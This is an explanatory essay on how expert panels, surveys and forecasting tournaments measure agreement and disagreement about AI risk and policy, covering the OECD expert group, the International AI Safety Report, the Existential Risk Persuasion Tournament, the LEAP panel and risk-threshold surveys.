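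People can agree that AI should be fair but disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. One expert may think the system is fair if it approves the same share of men and women. Another may think it is fair if men and women who are equally likely to repay have the same chance of approval. When repayment rates differ between men and women, the bank generally can't meet both standards, so someone who endorsed the principle of fairness may still consider the system unfair.

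In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher of technology Brent Mittelstadt argued that it was too early to celebrate a consensus on principles that hid deep political and moral disagreements. The principles for AI resemble those of medical ethics, but doctors also have a common aim, formal duties to their patients, a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that can punish misconduct. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack all of these.

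A defender of general principles could reply that medicine also began without these institutions. Doctors had an oath long before they had licensing boards, and a shared vocabulary may help people build the institutions later. This is a fair point, and Mittelstadt objects only to treating the principles as an achievement in themselves.

Vague wording can mislead people who did not sign it, even if everyone who did knows that it is vague. An official who reads that experts agree on controlling dangerous models may think that they support the bill on her desk. Vagueness also gives an advantage to whoever fills in the details. If company engineers write the technical standard for "adequate testing", campaigners who supported the principle may find that they have lent their names to a standard they would have opposed.

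### Does consensus leave out the extremes?

A well-known cautionary example is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. These figures excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not yet understand it well enough to model it. The IPCC acknowledged this, but a city that planned its sea wall from the range alone would not have allowed for the most dangerous possibility.

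In *The limits of consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised this effect of seeking consensus. Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that experts agree most easily on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, so a report that focuses on agreement may exclude or play down the extremes. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

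Similarly, a minister who read only the OECD's list of ten priority risks would not learn that some of the experts considered loss of control among the most important.

Leaving out extreme possibilities can be reasonable. Some have little evidence behind them, and a report that gave every alarming idea equal space would be useless. It could also make a fringe view look like one side of a balanced debate. But a possibility can have weak evidence because it is unlikely or because nobody has been able to study it yet, as was the case with the missing ice.

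Bommasani replies that a good process for reaching consensus doesn't have to force one. The IPCC's scientists reach agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. When they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. They can also describe alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

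Keeping the extremes in a summary may be harder for AI than for climate change. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national rivalries. A government that wants to lead in AI has a reason to remove the extremes, even if the scientists want to keep them.

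### One statement in five versions

Making a general statement more specific one step at a time can help show where disagreements enter. The statements below are illustrative and no panel has rated them. The rule in the last version is invented and differs from the European Union's actual law on AI.

| | Statement | What experts could newly disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Governments should control dangerous models. | Very little, since hardly anyone favours uncontrolled danger |
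| 2 | Developers should test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. | Whether the danger comes from a model's abilities or from how people use it, and whether testing before release is early enough |
| 3 | The law should require outside assessors to run these tests on every model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. | Whether to have a law at all, who chooses the assessors, and whether computing power is a good measure of danger |
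| 4 | If the tests show that such a model would give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the developer must not release it until a regulator has approved its safeguards. | How much help is "substantial", whether the tests can measure it, and whether a delay is the right response |
| 5 | The EU's AI Office must enforce this rule, and must fine any developer that breaks it 5% of its worldwide annual revenue. | Whether this authority is competent and independent enough, whether the fine is fair, and what to do about developers outside Europe |

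The 10²⁶ figure in version 3 comes from an executive order by President Joe Biden, which required developers to report safety-test results for models trained with more computing power than that. Bommasani finds no consensus on such thresholds. Some researchers support them if governments design them well, others consider computing power a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside more direct measures. Regulators can measure training computation reliably, but they may learn much more about the danger from data on how people use a released model, which would be harder to collect.

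Version 4 adds a trigger and a consequence, and there is evidence that real experts disagree at this point. The OECD surveyed its expert network about thresholds for advanced AI and held a public consultation, which drew 45 responses. According to the OECD summary, the organisers presented preliminary results at the expert group's November 2024 meeting. Participants agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed one. They also wanted thresholds to be enforceable, justified and able to survive changes in technology. But they disagreed about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

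At the same meeting, some experts distinguished how much risk a society should accept, which is a matter of values, from how much risk a model creates, which researchers can try to measure. Version 4 combines the two questions. One expert might oppose it because it allows too little risk, while another might accept the level of risk it allows but distrust the test. More research could persuade the second expert but probably not the first.

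The penalty in version 5 raises problems that would not come up in a discussion of version 1. A fine of 5% of revenue would be $500 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue and nothing for a university laboratory with no revenue, even if the laboratory had published the same model for anyone to download. An expert who worries most about open models might therefore reject the rule as too weak, while one who worries about European companies might reject it as too harsh.

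Small losses of support at each step can add up. Suppose that all of 100 experts accept version 1, and that each later version loses 15% of the remaining supporters. Version 2 keeps 85 supporters, version 3 about 72, version 4 about 61 and version 5 about 52. If consensus requires 80% support, the panel reaches it only on the first two versions. The 48 who reject version 5 also disagree with each other, since some want a stricter rule, some a looser one and some a different regulator.

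More detail doesn't always reduce support, however. An expert might reject version 1 because she suspects that "control" would mean a licence for every open model, then accept version 5 because it applies to only a few very large ones. In the survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, nearly all the respondents supported quite specific practices such as outside audits. Organisers could ask experts about every version and publish the point at which they start to disagree.

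### How can a report show disagreement?

#### The Oxford Process

In the Oxford Process (2022), international lawyers look for points of agreement about the law on cyberattacks, according to the document linked in the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). The OECD's secretariat instead understood the process as a way for opponents to agree on a fair description of their dispute.

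The lawyers held their first workshop in May 2020, as attacks on hospitals increased during the pandemic. They agreed that international law prohibits a state from launching cyber operations that seriously harm essential medical services in another state, but disagreed about why. Some relied on sovereignty, and others on human rights, the law of war or the ban on interfering in other countries' affairs. The organisers published the conclusion without specifying the reason. They have since produced four more statements, on vaccine research, elections, information operations and ransomware, and over a hundred international lawyers have signed each one.

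This is the kind of agreement on results that Sunstein describes, and almost the opposite of what the OECD members advised. The organisers wanted to get beyond the widely accepted general claim that international law applies in cyberspace, and did so by discussing particular targets and methods with technical experts present. In one workshop, a security specialist explained that just breaking into a network that holds vaccine-trial data could force researchers to abandon the trial. The lawyers then agreed to treat the break-in itself as harmful.

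A foreign minister whose country's hospitals come under attack can cite the statement and its signatories, but she can't use it to predict how the lawyers would judge a new kind of attack. They supported the statement for different reasons, which might lead them to different conclusions about the new case. The statements also emphasise unity, so anyone interested in the disagreements has to read the separate workshop reports.

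#### An agreed description of the dispute

The secretariat's description better fits another Oxford project, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin Restatements*, although the OECD summary doesn't name it. For each restatement, six to ten scientists with different views on a contested topic revise a draft paragraph by paragraph until everyone is content. They then send it to 30 to 50 other researchers, companies, campaign groups and officials for comment. Topics have included bovine tuberculosis, pesticides and low-level radiation.

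Each paragraph has a code for the strength of its evidence. The codes for bovine tuberculosis, for example, distinguish strong data from expert opinion and from projections with substantial uncertainty. For *A restatement of the natural science evidence base*, which covers chemicals that disrupt animals' hormones, the scientists asked 28 outside parties, including the chemical industry and conservation groups, whether the text covered the literature fairly and avoided taking sides on policy.

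Ella Adlen, who manages the series, writes in *Badgers, bees, beams, floods, and hormones* (2019) that the scientists found strong evidence that chemicals called PCBs have severely reduced breeding in some killer whale populations. They found far less evidence about what happens when wild animals encounter many chemicals at once. She says the grading often reveals why scientists disagree. The reason may be missing data, conflicting assumptions, different values or selective use of evidence.

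A policymaker can use such a document to check whether a lobbyist's claim has good evidence behind it, and to decide which research to fund. The scientists deliberately avoid recommending policies or settling debates, so she still has to decide what to do. The format would suit some AI questions, such as how much current models help people carry out cyberattacks. It would work less well for the chance of losing control of a future system, since most paragraphs would be coded as expert opinion or projections.

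Argument maps also show how claims depend on one another. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) describes a trial in which researchers mapped papers from one academic debate. The maps show whether experts dispute an empirical assumption or the theory that connects it to the conclusion. Officials can then see which new evidence would matter, but the maps don't assess how strong each argument is. Mapping also takes so much work that the researchers covered only four papers from a literature spread over dozens of journals.

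#### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio leads the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit. According to Bommasani, 96 experts worked on the 2025 edition, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the United Nations. Their main purpose was to review the evidence, not to create a consensus where none existed.

The writers therefore describe opposing views where experts disagree. The interim edition covered differing opinions on the likelihood of extreme risks, including large-scale unemployment and AI-enabled terrorism, according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The writers also tried to explain the differences. When Bengio presented a draft to the OECD group in November 2024, one of the main findings was that experts disagree about some risks chiefly because they disagree about how fast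 AI's abilities will grow.

Sometimes the writers found that experts agreed on how to approach a question but not on its answer. For example, experts disagreed about how dangerous open models are, but largely agreed on judging them by their "marginal" risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. If a criminal can find the same instructions in a library, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Bommasani sees this kind of consensus as useful because it gives people who disagree a common procedure for reducing their uncertainty.

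A policymaker can learn from such a report what a dispute depends on. If it depends on the speed of progress, she can follow the evidence on that and prepare a law that takes effect once models reach a certain level of ability. But describing two views doesn't show how many experts hold each one. "Some experts expect this and others do not" is true whether the panel divides 50 to 50 or 95 to 5, and readers may well imagine an even split.

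#### The distribution of answers

At the OECD group's November 2024 meeting, participants asked for a clear way to handle their disagreements and for publications that reflected them. One expert suggested collecting everyone's opinions and presenting the distribution of responses instead of relying on consensus.

With the distribution of answers, a policymaker can count the experts who hold extreme views and apply her own threshold for consensus. She would still need the experts' reasons, and she shouldn't treat the percentages as votes, because the organisers chose the panel.

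Publishing the answers can also expose what individual experts said. In a group of 54, a breakdown by type of employer could identify the one or two people from a particular company. The organisers can avoid this by leaving out the breakdown, but readers then can't check whether the disagreement follows the experts' commercial interests.

#### Four scenarios without probabilities

The OECD took a different approach in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, used expert interviews, published research and past trends to describe four broad paths for AI:

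| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with frequent errors | Detailed instructions, background information and checking |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Clearly defined tasks, guidance and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take a person a month | Broad goals and limits |
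| Progress accelerates | Intellectual work as well as people or better, including revising its own strategic goals | Cooperation where necessary |

Hobbs and colleagues considered all four plausible and gave none of them a probability, because they thought the future of AI was too uncertain. The experts they consulted agreed and had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress. By leaving out probabilities, the team avoided false precision and did not have to choose between experts with very different expectations.

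But "none of these can be ruled out" is itself a general statement. An expert who puts the chance of acceleration at 2% and one who puts it at 70% can both accept it. A scenario can also become outdated. The team used information available up to October 2025, and AI has advanced so much since then that a plateau at the October 2025 level is no longer possible, though progress could still stall at a higher level.

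Scenarios are most useful for testing plans. An education minister could ask how a proposed school curriculum would serve pupils in each of the four futures. If it works in only one, she might look for something more flexible.

The minister can't use the scenarios alone to decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a retraining programme costs €10 billion and would save €40 billion if progress accelerates, but nothing otherwise. On average, it pays for itself only if the chance of acceleration is above 25%. She could work out that threshold herself, but she would need to ask the experts how many of them put the chance higher.

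## What happens when experts are asked again?

Organisers question a panel again for three main purposes. In a Delphi study, they want experts to reconsider their answers after reading each other's reasons. In a repeated panel, they want to see how opinions change as AI changes. They may also want to find out how specific a shared view, such as the view that governments should control dangerous models, can become before experts start to disagree.

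These purposes call for different designs. Organisers have to keep the question the same to track opinion, but change it to make a shared view more specific. Panellists have to see each other's reasons to respond to them, but a change in tracked opinion is easier to interpret if they haven't seen those reasons. Organisers who reworded the items, circulated the old results and then waited a year couldn't tell what had caused any change in the answers.

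### Why answers draw together

Suppose ten experts rate the urgency of a problem from 0 to 10. Six answer 8 and four answer 3, so the mean is 6 and the variance is 6. In the next round, every answer is an 8 and the variance is zero. This could have happened in three ways:

- The four read about a test result they hadn't known of, and it convinced them.
- They saw that most of the panel had answered 8 and didn't want to stand out.
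- They dropped out, and only the other six answered again.

The mean and variance would be the same in each case, but only new information clearly makes the second result more trustworthy than the first. Following the majority can be reasonable, since disagreement from six capable colleagues is some evidence that you are wrong. But if four people copied the other six, the panel of ten has only six independent opinions.

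The simplest check is to ask everyone who changes an answer to explain why. Someone who learned something can usually say what it was. But people also invent good reasons afterwards, so a stronger test is to split the panel at random and show one half only the distribution of answers, and the other half the distribution and the written reasons. If both halves change their answers equally, the written reasons probably had little effect.

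Anonymity protects panellists from dominant colleagues, but they can still see what the majority thinks. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) notes that majority opinion can determine a panel's consensus and that organisers rarely document dissent.

One can check whether dissenters dropped out by comparing the first-round answers of the people who stayed (8 in the example) with those of the people who left (3). Speed and Metwally cite reports of Delphi studies that lost more than 90% of their participants. They also point out that organisers can influence the outcome, because panellists see only the organisers' summaries of each other's reasons.

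### A tournament designed to change minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether long debate leads experts to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, climate or biological threats. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team asked for people who would work in groups and write explanations that persuaded others to change their views.

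According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's commentary on the results, participants could earn money for persuasive arguments, for forecasts of nearer events such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what other participants would answer. The organisers rewarded these because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction.

A "catastrophe" had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. These were the final median forecasts for 2100, most of them from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

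| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

On AI, the experts' median forecast was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not.

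One possible explanation is that the debate lacked depth. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of them. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, would have preferred to discuss a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. In comments under the institute's announcement, another participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Their team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames. Anonymity may have protected people from pressure to conform, but it also gave them less reason to engage.

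But limited debate can't be the main explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up project devoted to AI alone, and the gap between that project's two groups hardly closed either.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the result is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when events won't prove them wrong for decades. People who weighed evidence as probability theory prescribes should have learned something from four months with well-informed opponents. The study also found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other people were about the long term. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, because someone who sincerely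 believes that only much more advanced AI will be dangerous would also give moderate forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for later.

The superforecasters and the experts agreed about much of the near future. They gave similar forecasts of how AI would score on three benchmarks by 2030. The superforecasters thought AGI was far away, but this does not fully explain why they were less worried about extinction. When the organisers told them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, still only a third of the experts' figure without that assumption.

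Drop-out may explain part of the remaining gap between the experts and the superforecasters. According to a comment under the announcement, 51% of the experts left the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more inclined to take extinction seriously. If so, the full group of experts would have given lower forecasts. Comparing the first forecasts of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed would show whether the commenter is right.

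The blogger, meanwhile, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI from 33% to 20–25% after reading the results. He knowingly moved towards the majority because so many careful people disagreed with him, even though the sceptics' arguments hadn't impressed him.

### The same people, nine months later

The institute's repeated panel, LEAP, follows what people think as AI develops, whereas the tournament's organisers wanted people to persuade each other. LEAP began in June 2025, and by November it had 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three monthly surveys. Experts also explain their forecasts in writing, and these explanations average 92 words.

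*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts to uncertainty within each person and 51% to differences between people. Even a debate that brought every expert to the same best guess would remove only about half of the variance if each expert stayed as unsure as before. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the combined forecast would be only 30% narrower, and a minister would still face a wide range of outcomes.

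In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first. It had asked panellists to spread 100% across the levels of impact that AI might have by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. These are the average expected levels for people who answered both times:

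| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody had organised a debate between them. People dropping out can't explain this, because the comparison includes only those who answered both times. Both groups watched the same nine months of progress, and the superforecasters probably revised their forecasts more because they had expected less. But the institute published its early results in November 2025, so some superforecasters may have changed their answers because they had seen the experts' answers.

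The public's views hardly changed, and the gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Events alone don't make people's views converge if some people follow the events much more closely than others.

Individual forecasts also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

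AI can also improve substantially while a survey is open. Experts in the same wave were asked to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. An expert answering on 10 May could therefore have known that most of the forecast increase had already happened, which an expert answering on 21 April could not have known. When a field changes this quickly, organisers need to record the date of each answer as well as the date of the wave.

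Some LEAP questions are harder to track because they ask panellists to predict each other's views. To avoid disputes about definitions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 might not expect the panel to agree until 2045 because she thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it. If her answer later changed, she might have changed her mind about AI or about her colleagues. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that readers and organisers can easily overlook this. After a critic found an error in how the institute had reported a question of this kind, it corrected both the announcement and the report.

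### From "control" to thresholds

In June 2024, a member of the OECD's expert group suggested surveying a wider set of experts on AI safety topics, including risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a point, fixed in advance, above which a developer must do more to make an AI system safe. Thresholds make a goal like "control dangerous models" more specific by setting when the control begins.

The OECD ran the survey that autumn with Jonas Schuett, who had led the 2023 survey about good practice at AI labs. The organisers invited 379 people to take part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 268 from the OECD's network and 111 other AI researchers. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). This was a new, larger panel answering new questions, not a second round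 for the original panel.

The survey distinguished four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold depends on the computing power used to train a model. A risk threshold depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. A red line is a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

The strongest agreement was on verification by outsiders (a mean of 1.56) and on the danger of conflicts of interest in setting thresholds (1.54). Participants rejected leaving the decision to AI companies alone (−1.43) much more firmly than leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). On what should happen after a system crosses a threshold, the means varied widely:

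| What the system crosses | What the developer should do | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Examine the system further before release | 1.49 |
| Red line | Notify an independent public body | 1.35 |
| Red line | Pause development and deployment | 1.27 |
| Capability threshold | Add safeguards | 1.23 |
| Compute threshold | Carry out further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Capability threshold, if adequate safeguards are impossible | Pause development and deployment | 0.83 |
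| Any threshold | Tell the public | 0.81 |
| Risk threshold | Follow a strict rule, such as "do not deploy" | 0.00 |

Schuett and colleagues understate the agreement among experts when they write in their summary that experts agreed on reporting breaches but not on what else companies should do. Support for pausing at a red line was clearly stronger than support for telling the public.

However, experts' support for pausing at a red line comes partly from how the term is defined. If a capability is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, it is hard to argue for carrying on. The real dispute is over which capabilities count as red lines. Schuett and colleagues reproduce five red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in 2024, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They report no ratings for these five, so the survey doesn't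 show whether the experts who would pause at a red line would choose the same one.

The average score of zero for a strict rule probably doesn't reflect two opposed camps. An even split between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" would have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest that Schuett and colleagues report for any statement is 0.97. (This assumes that they calculated it from individual answers in the usual way.) Many participants may have been unsure, since they also agreed that nobody has a reliable method for estimating the risks (1.23). If so, better methods for estimating the risks could increase support for a strict rule without anyone changing their values.

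The statement that some thresholds should depend on training compute had that highest standard deviation. On average, people from the private sector slightly opposed using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). The private-sector means are all multiples of 1/12 and the others of 1/33, which suggests that this comparison covers only 45 people, 12 from the private sector and 33 from elsewhere.

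About 160 people answered the opening questions, but only about 116 reached the questions on what to do after a threshold is breached. Anyone who thought thresholds were a bad idea had good reason to quit early, and the survey never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

The OECD's public consultation partly remedied this by asking open questions. Of the 45 people who responded, 25 called training compute an imperfect guide to risk, and 26 thought that compute thresholds should only supplement other kinds of threshold. Three considered them sufficient alone. For systems over a threshold, 15 suggested continuous monitoring and 13 rules on accountability or liability. Some respondents wanted thresholds based on where a system is used and how many people it reaches, which would cover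 a mediocre model used in a hospital but not a powerful one used only in a laboratory.

The survey provided much less information about cost. Participants agreed that companies facing a middling level of risk should add safeguards unless the costs are "grossly disproportionate" to the benefits (0.90), but people who accept that rule can still differ by a factor of ten on what counts as grossly disproportionate.

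### Narrower work at the OECD

The expert group's co-chairs proposed a "narrow, deep, and unique" strategy for its second year, according to the OECD summary of the June 2024 meeting. Members wanted small sub-groups because 65 people could hardly all contribute to one discussion. None of the proposals presented at that meeting would have repeated the 2023 ratings. The ratings therefore show what the experts thought in 2023, but not whether their convergence on dangerous models and concentrated power has lasted.

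In March 2025, the group began two narrower studies, one on how AI's abilities might develop and one on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Members still disagreed about scope. Several found the draft scenarios too limited because they varied only AI's abilities and left out matters such as who controls the leading models. Others replied that scenarios have to be limited to be comparable. The OECD summary describes a compromise in which the group would start with technical abilities and add the social and political context later. This delayed work on concentration of power, one of the two main points on which the group had converged.

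Members also objected to the target year of 2035 because policymakers needed to know what might happen by 2030, and the published scenarios used 2030 instead. The plan had included assessing how likely each scenario was, but the final report left this out. In the study of agents, one expert doubted that "agentic AI" was a coherent category at all.

### Britain rewrites its scenarios

The British government has revised a set of AI scenarios that its Government Office for Science first made in 2023 with over 70 experts. They identified five major uncertainties, such as how capable and how safe AI would be, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that didn't make sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

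The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced that set in June 2026. The team kept the method and most of the uncertainties but rewrote all the evidence and all five stories. They separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it, because widespread use might either replace workers or help them. They also added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", to balance risks with opportunities.

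The revision keeps a planning tool up to date, but it can't show how much expert opinion has changed. Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, and the team defines its ends relative to the present. A 1 for capability in the 2026 set still means AI substantially more capable than 2026 systems. To measure a change of opinion, the team would have needed to ask the same experts about a fixed level of ability both times, as LEAP does.

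Like the OECD, the Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios. But it says in its key findings that a few large companies will probably continue to dominate frontier AI, and in one of its five scenarios many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Readers can infer that the team considers that scenario less likely than the others, but not how much less likely.

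### A second round for one item

The OECD group's agreement on controlled training and deployment of high-risk models would be a good candidate for a proper second round. It has four parts that experts could dispute separately:

| Part | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who decides whether a model may go ahead? | The developer, a national regulator, an international body |
| Trigger | What brings a model under the rule? | Training compute, a dangerous ability found in tests, an estimate of risk |
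| Measure | What must then happen? | A report to the government, an outside assessment, a pause |
| Cost | What would you accept in return? | A three-month delay, higher prices, fewer competitors |

The organisers could proceed as follows:

1. Put the original item, unchanged, to everyone who rated it the first time. This shows whether opinion has moved before any new wording can affect it.
2. Ask about the four parts separately, with "don't know" as an option.
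3. Test rival wordings, such as "licence" and "approval before release", on random halves of a larger group.
4. Collect everyone's reasons before showing any results, and ask each person what evidence would change her answer.
5. Send back the full distribution of answers with the best arguments for each position, without names. Let the people who made those arguments check the summary first.
6. Ask again. Anyone who changes an answer should state whether the cause was a new fact, a better argument, a misunderstanding of the question or the number of people who disagreed.
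7. Stop when few answers change and no new reasons appear, or after a maximum number of rounds fixed at the start. Publish any remaining split, along with the first answers of everyone who left.

The panel should also vote on complete proposals, because agreement on the parts doesn't guarantee agreement on the whole. Suppose 70% of experts support the most popular answer to each of the four questions. Each answer then has 30% against it, which adds up to 120% across the four, so every expert could object to at least one part. With 80% support for each part, the share who support all four could be as low as 20%. People may still accept a package that includes something they dislike, but the organisers can't know that without asking.

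Asking again might show that 34 of 40 experts want an outside assessment of any model with a dangerous ability, and that 31 would still want one if it delayed release by three months. The 40 might split 21 to 19 over whether a regulator should make the final decision. An official could then start drafting the assessment rule, knowing that the regulator's powers need a political decision.

### Can language models do some of the work?

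A second round like this produces a lot of text. LEAP's participants had written 1.7 million words of explanation by November 2025, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 113 hours. A language model can sort these explanations and draft summaries in minutes. It may also merge an unusual argument into a common one, as human organisers do. Organisers can correct this by showing panellists the summary and asking whether their argument is in it.

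Speed and Metwally tested Google's Gemini as a panellist. They gave it 40 questions on which medical experts had already published a consensus and told it to use only evidence from before each study. They report that it fully matched the experts on 38 of the 40 (95%), but elsewhere in the paper they give the result as 84% of 32. Gemini may have learned some of the published conclusions in training, and an instruction to use only older sources wouldn't remove them from the model.

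Gemini sided with the majority of six sleep specialists on 19 of 20 questions about insomnia. The exception was a class of sleeping drugs on which the specialists were divided, partly because long-term data were lacking. Gemini endorsed the drugs without reservation. In a later test, on endurance training, it chose "neutral" or "unsure" much less often than the human experts did, and it never gave reasons from practical experience. The model did well where experts agreed and the literature was large, but it missed their disagreement. This is a serious weakness for AI policy, where officials most need to know what divides people.

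Ross and Ross replaced human panellists with a single Gemini model, which played five experts discussing Germany's move to clean energy. They told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but still required them to reach a consensus on every item. The method is cheap, and anyone can rerun it with different assumptions. Ross and Ross also kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so readers can trace each decision far more easily than in most human workshops.

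But five characters played by one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement isn't evidence that five people would agree. Because the characters had to reach consensus, we also can't tell which questions would have remained unresolved. Ross and Ross suggest having different models play the experts, which would help somewhat, although companies train their models on much of the same text.

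A simulated panel is more useful for testing a questionnaire. Before sending it to 50 busy experts, organisers could give it to several models to find ambiguous wording, missing options and arguments that nobody on the team had thought of. A poor suggestion at this stage does little harm, because the experts can reject it.

AI systems can also give forecasts of their own, as long as readers can tell them apart from the experts'. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts and reasons from three AI systems beside the medians of a human panel. The systems produced their forecasts on different dates between mid-June and late July, so a gap between two forecasts could reflect a few weeks of news as well as a difference in judgement.

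## Who is asked, and how accurate have they been?

The share of experts who hold a view depends partly on who is on the panel, and a widely held view can still be wrong. There is now some evidence on the accuracy of experts' forecasts, because AI has already reached many of the milestones that panels were asked about.

### How people get onto a panel

Organisers who invite experts by name, as the OECD did, can make sure their panel includes people from several professions and countries. But nobody has a list of all AI experts, so the organisers can't tell how much their panel differs from the field. If they find new members by asking existing ones, they may end up with people who know each other and think alike.

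Open recruitment reaches people the organisers don't know, but only those interested enough to volunteer. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic put a short quiz about AI and the economy on its website. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's survey research, reports that 23,075 people from 146 countries took the quiz within 48 hours. The sample is large, but it consists of people who visit an AI company's website and like thinking about the future of AI.

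AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. For its 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six venues. Outsiders can check who qualifies, and selection doesn't depend on the organisers' opinion of anyone. But the rule leaves out people who work on AI without publishing, and those it includes may be good at training neural networks but know little about labour markets or treaties.

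Employees of AI companies use the newest models every day and may see them before anyone else. But people who expect AI to change the world are probably more likely to apply for these jobs, and employees often gain financially if their company succeeds. So their forecasts may reflect better information, a shared outlook or both.

In a 2024 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), male AI experts were more optimistic about AI than female ones. Two panels drawn from the same professions could therefore differ in optimism if one included a larger share of women.

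### People who don't answer

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If half of the participants in such a survey held some view, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on how many of the other 85% held it. The real error is almost certainly much smaller than this range allows, but sample size alone can't rule out a large one. Organisers need evidence that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

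AI Impacts tried to prevent bias by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and by paying participants. It also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Since only about one researcher in ten was a woman, this made little difference. If men and women differed by 10 percentage points on a question, women's lower response rate would shift the overall result by about a third of a percentage point.

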